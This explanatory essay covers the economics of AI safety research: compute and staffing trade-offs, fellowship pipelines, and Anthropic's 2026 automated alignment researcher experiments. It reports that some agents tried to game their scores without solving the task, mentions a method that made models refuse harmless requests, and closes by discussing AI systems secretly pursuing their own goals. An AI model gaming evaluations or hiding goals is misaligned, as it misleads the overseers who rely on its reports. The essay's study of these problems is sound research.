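Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a version of the rule that is easier to check. When doubling all inputs doubles output, each input's share of spending should equal its elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Suppose a team spends 60% of its budget on compute and the rest on researchers, and that 1% more compute would raise output by 0.8%, while 1% more researchers would raise it by 0.2%. The team has too little compute, because an extra dollar spent on compute would raise output about 2.7 times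 as much as an extra dollar spent on researchers.

This rule doesn't depend on the size of the catastrophe. A given increase in research output reduces risk by the same amount whether it comes from compute or researchers, so the value of that reduction multiplies both sides of the equation and cancels. A developer that ignores most of the public's losses will set too small a safety budget, but at given prices it has no reason to divide that budget inefficiently.

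The price of chips may differ inside the company, though. When chips are scarce, the revenue a developer gives up by assigning one to safety may be well above the market rent. In that case r is very high for the developer, which will prefer a safety team with many researchers and few chips. This could explain the refused requests at OpenAI, but so could a lack of interest in the research.

For the CES function, the rule gives the best ratio of compute to researchers:

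K/L = (γ/(1−γ) · w/r)^σ

If the weights and prices are equal, the team spends half its budget on each input. If the price of compute then halves, a team with an elasticity of 2 buys so much more compute that compute's share of spending rises to 67%. With an elasticity of 0.5, compute's share falls to 41%, because the team can't use many more chips without more people and spends much of the saving on hiring. An economist can therefore estimate the elasticity from how companies changed their mix as chips became cheaper.

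### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu did this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and the price of compute from the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using. Taking logarithms of the equation for K/L gives a straight line:

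ln(K/L) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

The slope came out at 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then considered that raw compute might be the wrong thing to count. As frontier models grow, an experiment that tells researchers something about them may have to grow too. In their second version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

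E = x·K/T

Here T is the compute the company uses to train its models, and x measures how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If researchers can learn what they need at a thousandth of full scale, x is 1,000. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so experiments and researchers look like near-perfect complements.

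The same spending history can suggest that compute and researchers are substitutes or that they are complements, depending on whether compute is priced by the unit or by the frontier-scale experiment. Compute became much cheaper per unit relative to researchers, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if the two were substitutes. But training runs grew so quickly that a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. Companies still put a growing share of their money into experiments, as they would if researchers couldn't replace them.

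Neither estimate is solid. The first falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which would make the inputs mild complements rather than substitutes.

The second regression has a more awkward problem because training compute appears on both sides. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio were different but constant, the slope would stay the same. But the regression also includes training compute as an explanatory variable, so only headcount is left to explain, and the headcounts include product and operations staff. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed over time.

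Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and say that any of several inputs could limit AI research. Human labor could be the limit if AI agents can help with only some parts of the work. Experimental compute could be the limit if it and model capabilities are strong complements. Data, training compute, or the compute for running AI systems that do research could also be the limit.

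By one estimate, 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of released models. A company that follows the rule for the best mix would spend that way only if experiments mattered a lot. However, the rule applies to shares of all spending, including salaries, and this estimate covers only compute. The mix is also changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

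The best evidence would come from a developer that gave its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. Since that is expensive, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But in the table above, the answers for twice the researchers differ by only 13 percentage points between an elasticity of 0.5 and one of 2, and few managers could guess that precisely. Asking about ten times the researchers would distinguish the two elasticities much better, if managers could imagine having that many.

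*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, to describe how easily one research task replaces another. That number comes from a model of AI automation in the wider economy. Tadepalli's model leaves out shortages of experimental compute.

### Which safety work needs frontier-scale compute

None of these estimates separates safety research from other AI research. For a safety team, x matters a lot, because research on small models needs few chips, and theoretical work and designing new tests need hardly any. OpenAI's announcement said that researchers could study many alignment problems on the models available at the time.

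Some behavior may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers can't study it in small ones. They need access to a frontier model, but they can often run or adapt an existing one, which costs far less than training one from scratch. The deliberately misaligned models in OpenAI's plan could be made this way. The most expensive project would be to test whether one way of training a frontier model produces safer behavior than another, since a convincing answer might take several training runs near full scale. Extra researchers can't replace those runs, so the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is close to zero.

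A safety program is more flexible than any one project, because a team without enough compute can move its people to questions that need less of it. The team might then publish as much as before, but if the worst dangers appear only at large scale, its work could reduce the risk far less. The one source who told Kahn that ambitious ideas had stalled didn't say which ideas, so it's hard to know how much this happened at OpenAI.

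Automation may make the distinction between compute and researchers less clear, since AI agents can use compute to do research, as in Anthropic's experiments with automated safety researchers. The agents would still need chips for their experiments. Hiring and mentoring people also takes time, so a developer can't always correct a bad mix quickly. Some safety work needs time as well as people and chips. Fortune's sources said that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in 2024.

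A fixed percentage of compute is therefore a crude way to fund safety research. A team of theorists would leave most of a 20% share unused, while that share might be about right for a team that has to retrain frontier models. If final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, a team with 20% could have repeated all of that year's final runs twice. With 2%, it could have repeated a fifth of them.

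## Limits on growing a safety team

A safety team with plenty of chips still needs people who can decide how to use them. Most new safety researchers enter the field through fellowships, in which an established researcher supervises a newcomer's project for a few months. Good supervisors are now scarcer than applicants or money, which limits how much progress a larger budget can buy.

### Training programs

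The largest program is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, 2,210 people completed applications for summer 2026, up from 878 three cohorts earlier. About one in 18 got an offer. MATS added an autumn cohort in 2026, which makes three a year.

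While raising money for the 2026 programs, Ryan Kidd of MATS said each additional fellow costs $40,800. The cost has probably risen since then, because MATS is offering the winter 2027 cohort a stipend and compute worth a combined $43,200, plus free housing and food.

Anthropic runs the best-known fellowship program inside a developer. Anthropic planned the pilot for 10 to 15 people and says more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. UChicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* lists a weekly stipend of $3,850. With a compute budget of about $15,000 a month, a four-month place costs roughly $127,000, not counting benefits or the mentor's time.

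| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows Program |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 120 fellows per cohort | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 |
| Length | About three months | Four months |
| Stipend | $19,200 | About $67,000 |
| Compute | $24,000 | About $60,000 |
| Alumni | 75% of those from before 2026 work in the field | Over 35% joined Anthropic to work on safety |

Not every Anthropic fellow will be a safety researcher. The tracks in USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) include reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems, which are closer to capabilities work.

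Pivotal, one of many smaller programs, has had 129 alumni over seven cohorts and usually accepts about 3% of applicants. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, but the number of new researchers is lower because some people do several fellowships. Among the more than 600 alumni of nine programs covered in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, over 10% had done a second fellowship and roughly 80% were still in the field.

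Zurek suspects that the true share who stay is lower, particularly for short or remote programs. MATS's alumni survey had 123 respondents, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. A high share also doesn't show that a program led its alumni into safety careers, because people who can beat 17 other applicants might have found safety jobs anyway.

### How many people work on safety

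*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the most detailed recent count, puts the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025. Its author used an AI search tool to find organizations, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. The total comprises 620 people in technical work and 489 in governance, advocacy and similar work. The technical workforce had grown by about 21% a year.

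Among the main developers, the count includes 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, together about 15% of all technical safety staff counted. It also includes 10 governance staff at OpenAI and 10 at DeepMind.

These numbers contain errors in both directions. The spreadsheet lists Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. It also lists 25 people at a Cambridge institute, but a researcher there commented that perhaps a quarter of the institute's work was relevant. Another commenter thought the total was too low, because many academics do safety research at institutions that don't use the label.

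The estimate of Anthropic's safety staff looks especially doubtful now. Even if only half of its 200 fellows had finished the program and 35% of those had joined the company, that would be 35 hires, almost as many people as in the whole estimate. Either Anthropic's safety teams have grown a great deal since September 2025 or the estimate was too low.

In spring 2026, Zurek looked for a reliable headcount for that year and didn't find one. Extending the 21% trend by a year would give about 750 technical staff, but that is hard to reconcile with the fellowship numbers. If 2,000 people finished fellowships and 80% stayed in the field, it would gain 1,600 researchers in one year. The headcount may miss much of the field, far fewer fellows may find permanent jobs than the surveys suggest, or growth may have sped up sharply.

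### What employers can't find

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organizations told him they were short of senior people who could supervise others, even when they had the money to hire. A senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors well, so employers look for people who need hardly any supervision. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, more than ten hiring managers similarly said they struggled to find people who could own and lead work independently.

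Teichman's interviewees also said that AI tools were raising the level of skill expected of new hires. Experienced engineers notice when a program written by an AI is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and create work for someone else. Employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years.

Money for training is less scarce. The technical AI safety team at Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, made over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. At Kidd's price, that would pay for nearly 3,700 additional MATS fellows, far more than applied in summer 2026 and more than MATS could supervise.

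### Mentors

Suppose that each mentor trains three people a year and that one in ten of them becomes a mentor. If M is the number of mentors this year, next year's number is

M + 3 · 0.1 · M = 1.3·M

Capacity grows by 30% a year and doubles in about 2.6 years. The budget doesn't appear in the equation. A funder can pay for every place the mentors can fill, but once those places are full, more money adds no capacity unless it changes one of the two rates or brings in outside mentors.

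The assumption of three trainees a year per mentor is realistic for MATS, where each cohort has 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. A mentor who took part in all three cohorts in a year would train 3.6 people. The one-in-ten rate is invented, and the result is sensitive to it. At one in twenty, capacity would take five years to double.

The equation also optimistically assumes that a trainee becomes a mentor in one year. If it takes three years, growth drops from 30% to about 21%. Growth would be even slower if one mentor in ten also left each year.

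*AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by someone who helped to build MATS and admits to a conflict of interest, sets a goal of making the field 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. A tenfold increase requires growth of 33% a year, and a hundredfold increase requires 78%. The essay puts the actual growth of "deployed research talent" at 25% a year, which would make the field six times larger in eight years.

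But according to the same essay, applications to mentor at MATS were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, faster than applications from fellows. MATS turns down most would-be mentors (it accepted 27% for winter 2026), so the shortage is of mentors whom MATS considers good enough, not of people willing to mentor. Zurek also found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. Those programs have enough supervision, but they either lack applicants who meet their standard or fail to recognize them.

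Developers may well fail to recognize good safety researchers when they apply. MATS (2026) compared applications with the ratings mentors later gave the fellows. Depending on the cohort, the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings. A coding test that helped predict who got in had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. MATS could only check the people it admitted, who are more alike than the whole pool, but it seems likely that many rejected applicants would have done about as well.

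### Coordination

A team of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs. When a team grows from 10 people to 40, the number of pairs rises from 45 to 780, so it has about 17 times as many working relationships to maintain.

Suppose everyone on a safety team works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of that coordinating with each colleague. A team of ten would then spend 4.5 hours per person coordinating and have 355 hours left for research. A team of 40 would spend 19.5 hours per person and have 820 left, so four times as many people would do 2.3 times as much research. The total peaks at around 40 people, and a team of 60 would do only 630 hours of research.

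Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project from the people who are already behind, and each addition increases the amount of communication needed. Brooks called this law an outrageous oversimplification. It concerns projects near their deadline, when newcomers don't have time to make up for the work lost to training them. It applies much less to a research program that will run for years.

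Managers can reduce the time spent on coordination by dividing staff into teams. If 40 people work in four teams of ten and only the team leaders meet across teams, 186 pairs of people communicate (180 within teams and six between leaders) instead of 780. In the example, the 40 people would then have over 1,400 hours for research, almost exactly four times what ten people have. This works if the research divides into four separate projects, as many kinds of safety work do. For example, a group testing models for dangerous knowledge of biology doesn't need daily updates from a group studying deception. Coordination is most likely to limit team size when everyone is working to make one frontier model safe before its release, because that work is harder to split.

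### Duplication

Researchers in large fields waste effort when they unknowingly work on the same thing. If ten researchers each choose one of ten promising ideas at random, they will cover about 6.5 of the ideas on average. Forty researchers will cover 9.9, so the extra thirty add little. With a hundred ideas to choose from, ten researchers will cover 9.6 and forty will cover 33.

Growth economists represent this with an exponent on research labor. In the model that Charles Jones published in 1995, three decades before his work on AI risk, the flow of new ideas is

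δ·L^λ·A^φ

where L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder, and λ describes duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If it is below 1, they get in each other's way, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. The next researcher adds λ times as much as the average one. This loss comes on top of any shortage of compute.

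Samuel Kortum's 1993 work on patents gives a range of about 0.1 to 0.6 for the exponent relating research output to the number of researchers, and a 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves found an average of around 0.2. Doubling the number of researchers raises output by 52% if the exponent is 0.6 and by 15% if it is 0.2. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guess of 0.3 for annual safety spending falls within Kortum's range.

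These estimates may not apply directly to a safety team, because they come from whole industries and economies and mostly use patents as the measure of output. Errors in measuring research effort also push the estimates toward zero. An exponent below 1 reflects more than duplication, since a field that expands quickly may have to hire less able people. A developer can assign its researchers to different problems, which an entire economy cannot do, so its exponent is probably higher. The exponent may be lower for copies of a single AI model if they tend to produce the same ideas.

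The main argument that the field can absorb more people is that the number of ideas isn't fixed. *AI safety undervalues founders* lists eight research areas with room to grow, including AI control (using a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm) and unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model). If the essay is right, the people most worth paying for are those who open new areas. Teichman reached a similar view, although the employers he interviewed mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments in existing areas.

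### The case that these limits are temporary

Economists call the cost of expanding a workforce quickly an adjustment cost, and they distinguish it from the cost of employing the larger workforce. Starting early reduces the adjustment cost. A team of ten that hires 40 people in one year has four newcomers for every experienced member. If it instead grows by half each year, it reaches 50 people in four years and never has more than one newcomer for every two experienced members.

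The growth of AI developers supports this view. Frontier AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, according to *AI safety undervalues founders*, even though they also had to train newcomers and coordinate large teams. They could recruit from a much bigger pool of experienced engineers than safety research has. But the essay also blames the slow growth of safety organizations partly on funders, who sometimes restrained it for fear of lowering the field's quality, so the apparent limit may have been partly deliberate.

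Higher pay would ease the shortage for the employer offering it. The MATS stipend, about $1,600 a week over 12 weeks, is less than half of what Anthropic pays its fellows. But a developer that outbids a nonprofit for a senior researcher takes a mentor away from the nonprofit, so the field gains only if the money attracts people from outside it. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 such people, all experienced professionals who were actively trying to move into the field. However, Zurek reports that employers often have to choose between committed junior candidates and senior ones who care less about the mission.

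Outside grants already pay for much of the training. Coefficient Giving and the Good Ventures Foundation gave MATS about $20 million in 2025, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*. Outside funding makes economic sense because developers would train too few researchers on their own, knowing that competitors may hire them. Grants can also help an organization grow quickly. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes how Timaeus, a research group founded by MATS alumni, started in 2023 with $143,000, later merged with another organization and received a $160 million grant. But grantmakers are also scarce. Zurek cites an estimate of 30 to 60 people working on AI safety grants worldwide, who pass up promising opportunities because they have no time to assess them.

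A developer can grow its safety team fastest by moving staff from capabilities work, as Anthropic did with some engineers in 2026. They already know the company's code and how its models are trained. Teichman found that developers usually use such transfers to fill jobs putting safety measures into products, and that outsiders can't easily learn the work. Designing new safety research takes different skills, so a transferred engineer may still need a mentor. The company also gives up whatever the engineer would have built. Some large organizations in Teichman's interviews had room for more safety staff but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount rules, which their executives could change.

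### Telling a permanent limit from a temporary one

Starting early helps even if duplication is permanent, so its benefit doesn't show that duplication is temporary. If a team's annual output grows with the square root of its size (an exponent of 0.5), ten researchers working for four years produce twice as much as 40 researchers working for one, at the same cost in salaries.

A better test would follow a team for several years after it expands. If the problem is that newcomers need time to learn, output per researcher should fall and then recover. If duplication or coordination is a lasting limit, output per researcher should stay low even after everyone is trained. Measuring output would require judging the quality of the research instead of counting papers.

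The most useful figure on mentorship would be the share of former fellows who now supervise others, along with how long they took to get there. MATS reported 527 alumni by mid-2026, so it could calculate both. It could also randomly assign one fellow to some mentors and three or four to others. If fellows with busier mentors did just as well, programs could expand at once by giving each mentor more fellows. Existing data can't be used to tell whether they would. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over the four cohorts before summer 2026, but mentors' standards may have changed along with the fellows. Some critics think recent fellows are better engineers who understand less about why AI could be dangerous, and a mentor who mainly wants experiments done might not give them lower ratings for understanding less.

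## Anthropic's experiments with automated safety researchers

If experienced safety researchers are scarce, a developer can try giving some of their work to AI agents, which it can copy as long as it has chips to run them. Anthropic tried this in two experiments in 2026. Its automated alignment researchers propose a training method, write the code, run the experiment and use the result to choose what to try next. Both experiments recorded how a test score rose as the agents spent more hours and money. This comes close to measuring a safety production function, but it doesn't show how the test score relates to the probability of catastrophe.

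### Learning from a weaker model

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the agents a problem that imitates a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model labels training data, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (P − W)/(S − W)

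W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and P is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels. If W is 60%, S is 80% and P is 70%, the method has recovered half the gap between W and S.

The task was to pick the better of two chat replies, and both models were small (0.5 and 4 billion parameters). Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and recovered 97%. The agents' work cost about $18,000 for computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

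The agents may not have been cheaper than the two human researchers. If the researchers worked eight-hour days at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid participants in its second experiment, their week cost about $16,800 before computing costs. For a similar sum, the agents worked about seven times as many hours. The agents were also free to invent methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones. Nobody therefore knows what people would have achieved with 800 hours and the same freedom.

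The agents' best method also worked on two tasks it wasn't developed for, with a PGR of 0.94 on checking math and 0.47 on checking code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Their second-best method reached 0.75 on math but made results on code worse.

Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, and gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but the method Wen and colleagues describe had scored only 0.78 in the original experiment. They suspect their way of reading the production model's preferences was too crude. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on. One failed transfer doesn't prove much, but a developer can't assume that a gain on small models will carry over to the models it sells.

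### Ten known failures

The second experiment, in August, was broader. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten kinds of bad behavior that researchers already had tests for, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each, a team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to fix the behavior in a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a team could work for up to 48 hours.

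A method's score was the geometric mean, over three to five benchmarks, of the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scored zero. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

| Failure | Methods tried | Gap closed by the best | Human ideas | Hours until the agents passed the best human idea |
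|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | 5 | 0.0 |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | 6 | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% | 3 | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | 7 | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | 4 | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | none | – |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | 1 | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | none | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | none | – |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | 4 | 7.4 |

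The failure that received the most attempts ended with the lowest score, and the one that received the fewest ended with the highest, so the problem's difficulty mattered more than the number of attempts.

Chen and colleagues tested the results in three further ways. On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had not been optimizing. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The methods also made the models safer in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool in which one AI system talks to another and tries to provoke bad behavior.

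The fixes made the models less useful. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the same paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote that the methods preserved general capability. The wording in the later version is "largely preserving". Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods passed the experiment's capability check because it had too few test questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

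In a more realistic test, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours the agent tested over 50 sets of training data, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That set contained about 2,400 examples, which Anthropic says made it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. The comparison favors the agent, because it was optimizing for the same kind of Petri audit that produced the 65% figure, and Anthropic's normal training has to address many problems besides these ten. Still, the result is more encouraging than the failed transfer in April.

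### The comparison with human researchers

The human ideas in the table came from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to write down a training method and produced 30 ideas on seven failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average (95% confidence interval: 1.9 to 10.9 hours).

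Five agents working in parallel for 6.4 hours used 32 agent-hours. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher, so passing the best human idea cost about $130, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. The $4 doesn't include the chips used to train and test the models, which is probably much of the reason the April figure was $22.

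The human ideas were sometimes easy to beat. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the human ideas. Anthropic's summary also compares the 85% of the deception gap that the agents closed with the human researchers' 20%, but the first figure is the average of the best methods from several runs and the second is the average of all six human ideas. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

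Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison, for two reasons. The researchers, unlike the agents, could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 noisy results, so it is biased upward.

### Why more search buys less

The second caveat matters not only for fairness but also because picking the best of many attempts has diminishing returns of its own. Suppose that the scores of ideas are independent and normally distributed. The table gives the expected score of the best idea, with an example in which the average idea closes 20% of the gap and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points.

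| Ideas tried | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 35% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 52% |

A new idea only helps if it beats every earlier one. After N ideas, the chance that the next is the best so far is 1/(N+1), which is 9% after ten ideas and 0.1% after a thousand. Later improvements also tend to be smaller. Going from 10 ideas to 100 improves the best one by 1.0 standard deviation on average, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.7, so returns diminish even faster than logarithmic ones.

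By the same arithmetic, the contest with human researchers is weak evidence about who had the better ideas. There were six human ideas on deception and 163 agent methods. If both came from the same distribution, the best of all 169 would be an agent's with a probability of 163/169, or 96%. Multiplying the corresponding figures for all seven failures gives a 77% chance that the agents would win every comparison because they tried more ideas, even if their ideas were no better than the researchers'. Cheap attempts are valuable to a developer whether or not each one is clever. But a fair test of skill would give people the same number of attempts, and other groups could run one because Anthropic has released the software.

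Noise also inflates the winner's score. If the true quality of ideas has a standard deviation of 10 points and measurement adds an error with a standard deviation of 5, the highest-scoring of 150 ideas would appear to be about 30 points better than average, but its true advantage would be about 24.

### What the progress curves show

On average over the ten runs, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. An hour in that quarter therefore added about 12 times as much to the score as a later hour.

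Trying ideas at random would produce nearly the same curve. If the average idea closes none of the gap, the expected best of 37 independent ideas is 80% of the expected best of 150. The curve alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the agents were learning from earlier results or just trying more ideas. Later methods did score higher than earlier ones, which is separate evidence that the agents learned something.

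Chen and colleagues also ran two week-long searches on larger models, using Petri to score ten kinds of failure at once. The score, out of 100, combines how much of the gap a method closes with how many of the ten failures it improves.

| Time | Best score, GLM-4-32B | Best score, Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| First two hours | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| End of the first day | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| Third day | 18.3 | 38.7 |
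| End of the run | 21.6 | 38.7 |

The last 112 submissions brought no improvement on the larger model. On the smaller one, progress slowed after the first day but picked up again near the end, so a developer that stopped after three days would have missed some of the gain. Each run used 12 agents with eight chips each, or about 16,000 chip-hours in a week. At this scale, the $4 an hour for the agents is a small part of the total cost.

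The search also hit a limit that more hours might not remove. On the smaller model, one method scored 48.0, more than twice the winner's 21.6, but the rules excluded it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Of the 73 methods rejected in that run, 69 failed this check. A developer could get a much safer model by this measure if it accepted a less helpful one, but that loss of usefulness wouldn't appear in its research budget.

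Returns look even flatter on an independent audit, where the search that separated a mid-ranked method from the winner produced almost no improvement. For two of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues ran this audit, Petri, on methods from the bottom, middle and top of the ranking. On prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes), the untrained model scored 8.7 on a scale where 10 is the worst, the middle method scored 2.5, and the winner scored 2.1. On deception, the middle method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference within the margin of error.

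There are several possible reasons. The benchmarks may stop measuring anything that matters beyond a certain point, or the small models may already be about as safe as 30 minutes of training can make them. Returns may also be logarithmic, with four methods per failure being too few to show the continuing rise. The remedy would be better benchmarks in the first case, larger models or longer training in the second, and more search in the third.

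### Why parallel agents converge

The best-of-N calculation assumes that ideas are independent, but agents running in parallel often have the same ones. In April, Wen and colleagues gave each agent in a team of nine a different starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data, and gave a second team none. The second team soon concentrated on a few approaches, mainly self-training, and made much less progress than the first, though it still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers had.

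One likely cause is that the agents are copies of the same model, so given the same information they tend to find the same ideas promising. They also read the same literature. In August, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used one published technique, in which the model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers. A shared leaderboard adds to the effect, because building on the leading method is usually the easiest way to get a good score.

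Extra agents add less value when their ideas converge. If the scores of any two ideas have a correlation of ρ, the expected advantage of the best idea over the average is multiplied by √(1−ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the best of a hundred ideas is expected to score 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, which is lower than the expected best of ten independent ideas.

Assigning directions doesn't always keep agents' methods varied. In August, Chen and colleagues gave some teams working on jailbreaks five different human ideas, one for each agent. At first, these teams spread their attempts across the equivalent of 3.7 equally used kinds of method, compared with 2.8 for teams that shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 attempts, and by the second half of the run every team was using the equivalent of 1.3 kinds out of a possible eight. The extra variety didn't improve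 the final score.

The agents were directed differently in the two experiments, which may explain the conflicting results. The April directions were deliberately vague, and Wen and colleagues found in earlier trials that agents progressed much more slowly when given specific ideas written in advance. The August directions were specific ideas that the agents could abandon. Stopping the agents from sharing results might preserve variety, but in a single trial it lowered the share of the gap closed on sycophancy from 23% to 17%.

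Forcing the agents to be original had mixed effects. When they could only test methods that another model rated as surprising, the best score on sycophancy rose from 23% to 34%, while the score on power seeking stayed at 41%. In Petri tests, however, the method found under this restriction was much safer on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

### Evaluation as the scarce input

If agents can supply ideas and run experiments cheaply, something else will limit progress. Wen and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is moving to designing evaluations that agents can optimize for without learning to do well only on those evaluations.

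In an experiment where each team optimized its methods on a single benchmark, the gains mostly did not carry over to other benchmarks. A team working on prompt injection closed 71% of the gap on its own benchmark. On three others, the same method closed 69% of the gap, closed 2%, and widened it by 12%. Three teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark, together proposed 1,188 methods, but the average gain from their winning methods was close to zero on benchmarks they hadn't optimized. More search would not have helped these teams, but more benchmarks probably would have. The main experiment used three to five benchmarks for each failure, and its results did carry over.

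Someone has to make those benchmarks. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark, and they expect to need new ones as models improve. In both experiments, some agents tried to raise their scores without solving the problem, so the tests also have to be hard to game.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project takes 100 hours of developing and testing ideas and 50 hours of designing evaluations. At $150 an hour, it costs $22,500. If agents develop and test the ideas at $22 an hour and need no more hours than people, the cost falls to $9,700, of which evaluation design makes up 77%. Even if the agents were free, the project would still cost $7,500. The developer would then gain little from more agents but a lot from people who can design good tests. Such people may be as hard to find as the mentors that training programs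 lack.

The claim is plausible for problems like those in these experiments, where an attempt takes half an hour on one chip. It may not hold for failures that only appear after a model has worked for days, because each attempt would need long, expensive runs and compute could become the bottleneck instead. Chen and colleagues worry that safety would then improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure. Evaluation design might also become cheaper, and they suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. A person would still have to decide whether the test measured the right thing.

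### Problems that nobody can score

A more basic objection is that the experiments used problems with a numerical score, and the most dangerous problems may not have one. Anthropic acknowledges that it picked a task unusually well suited to automation and that most alignment problems are much messier.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute develop the objection in detail in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Before deploying a powerful system, a developer has to estimate the probability that it is secretly pursuing goals of its own. Testing this directly would mean putting the system where it could do serious harm, so researchers use substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what those results imply about the real system, and human judgment on such questions can be systematically wrong.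 Training agents on human approval would teach them to produce research that looks right to people, and the remaining errors would be the ones that reviewers are least likely to notice.

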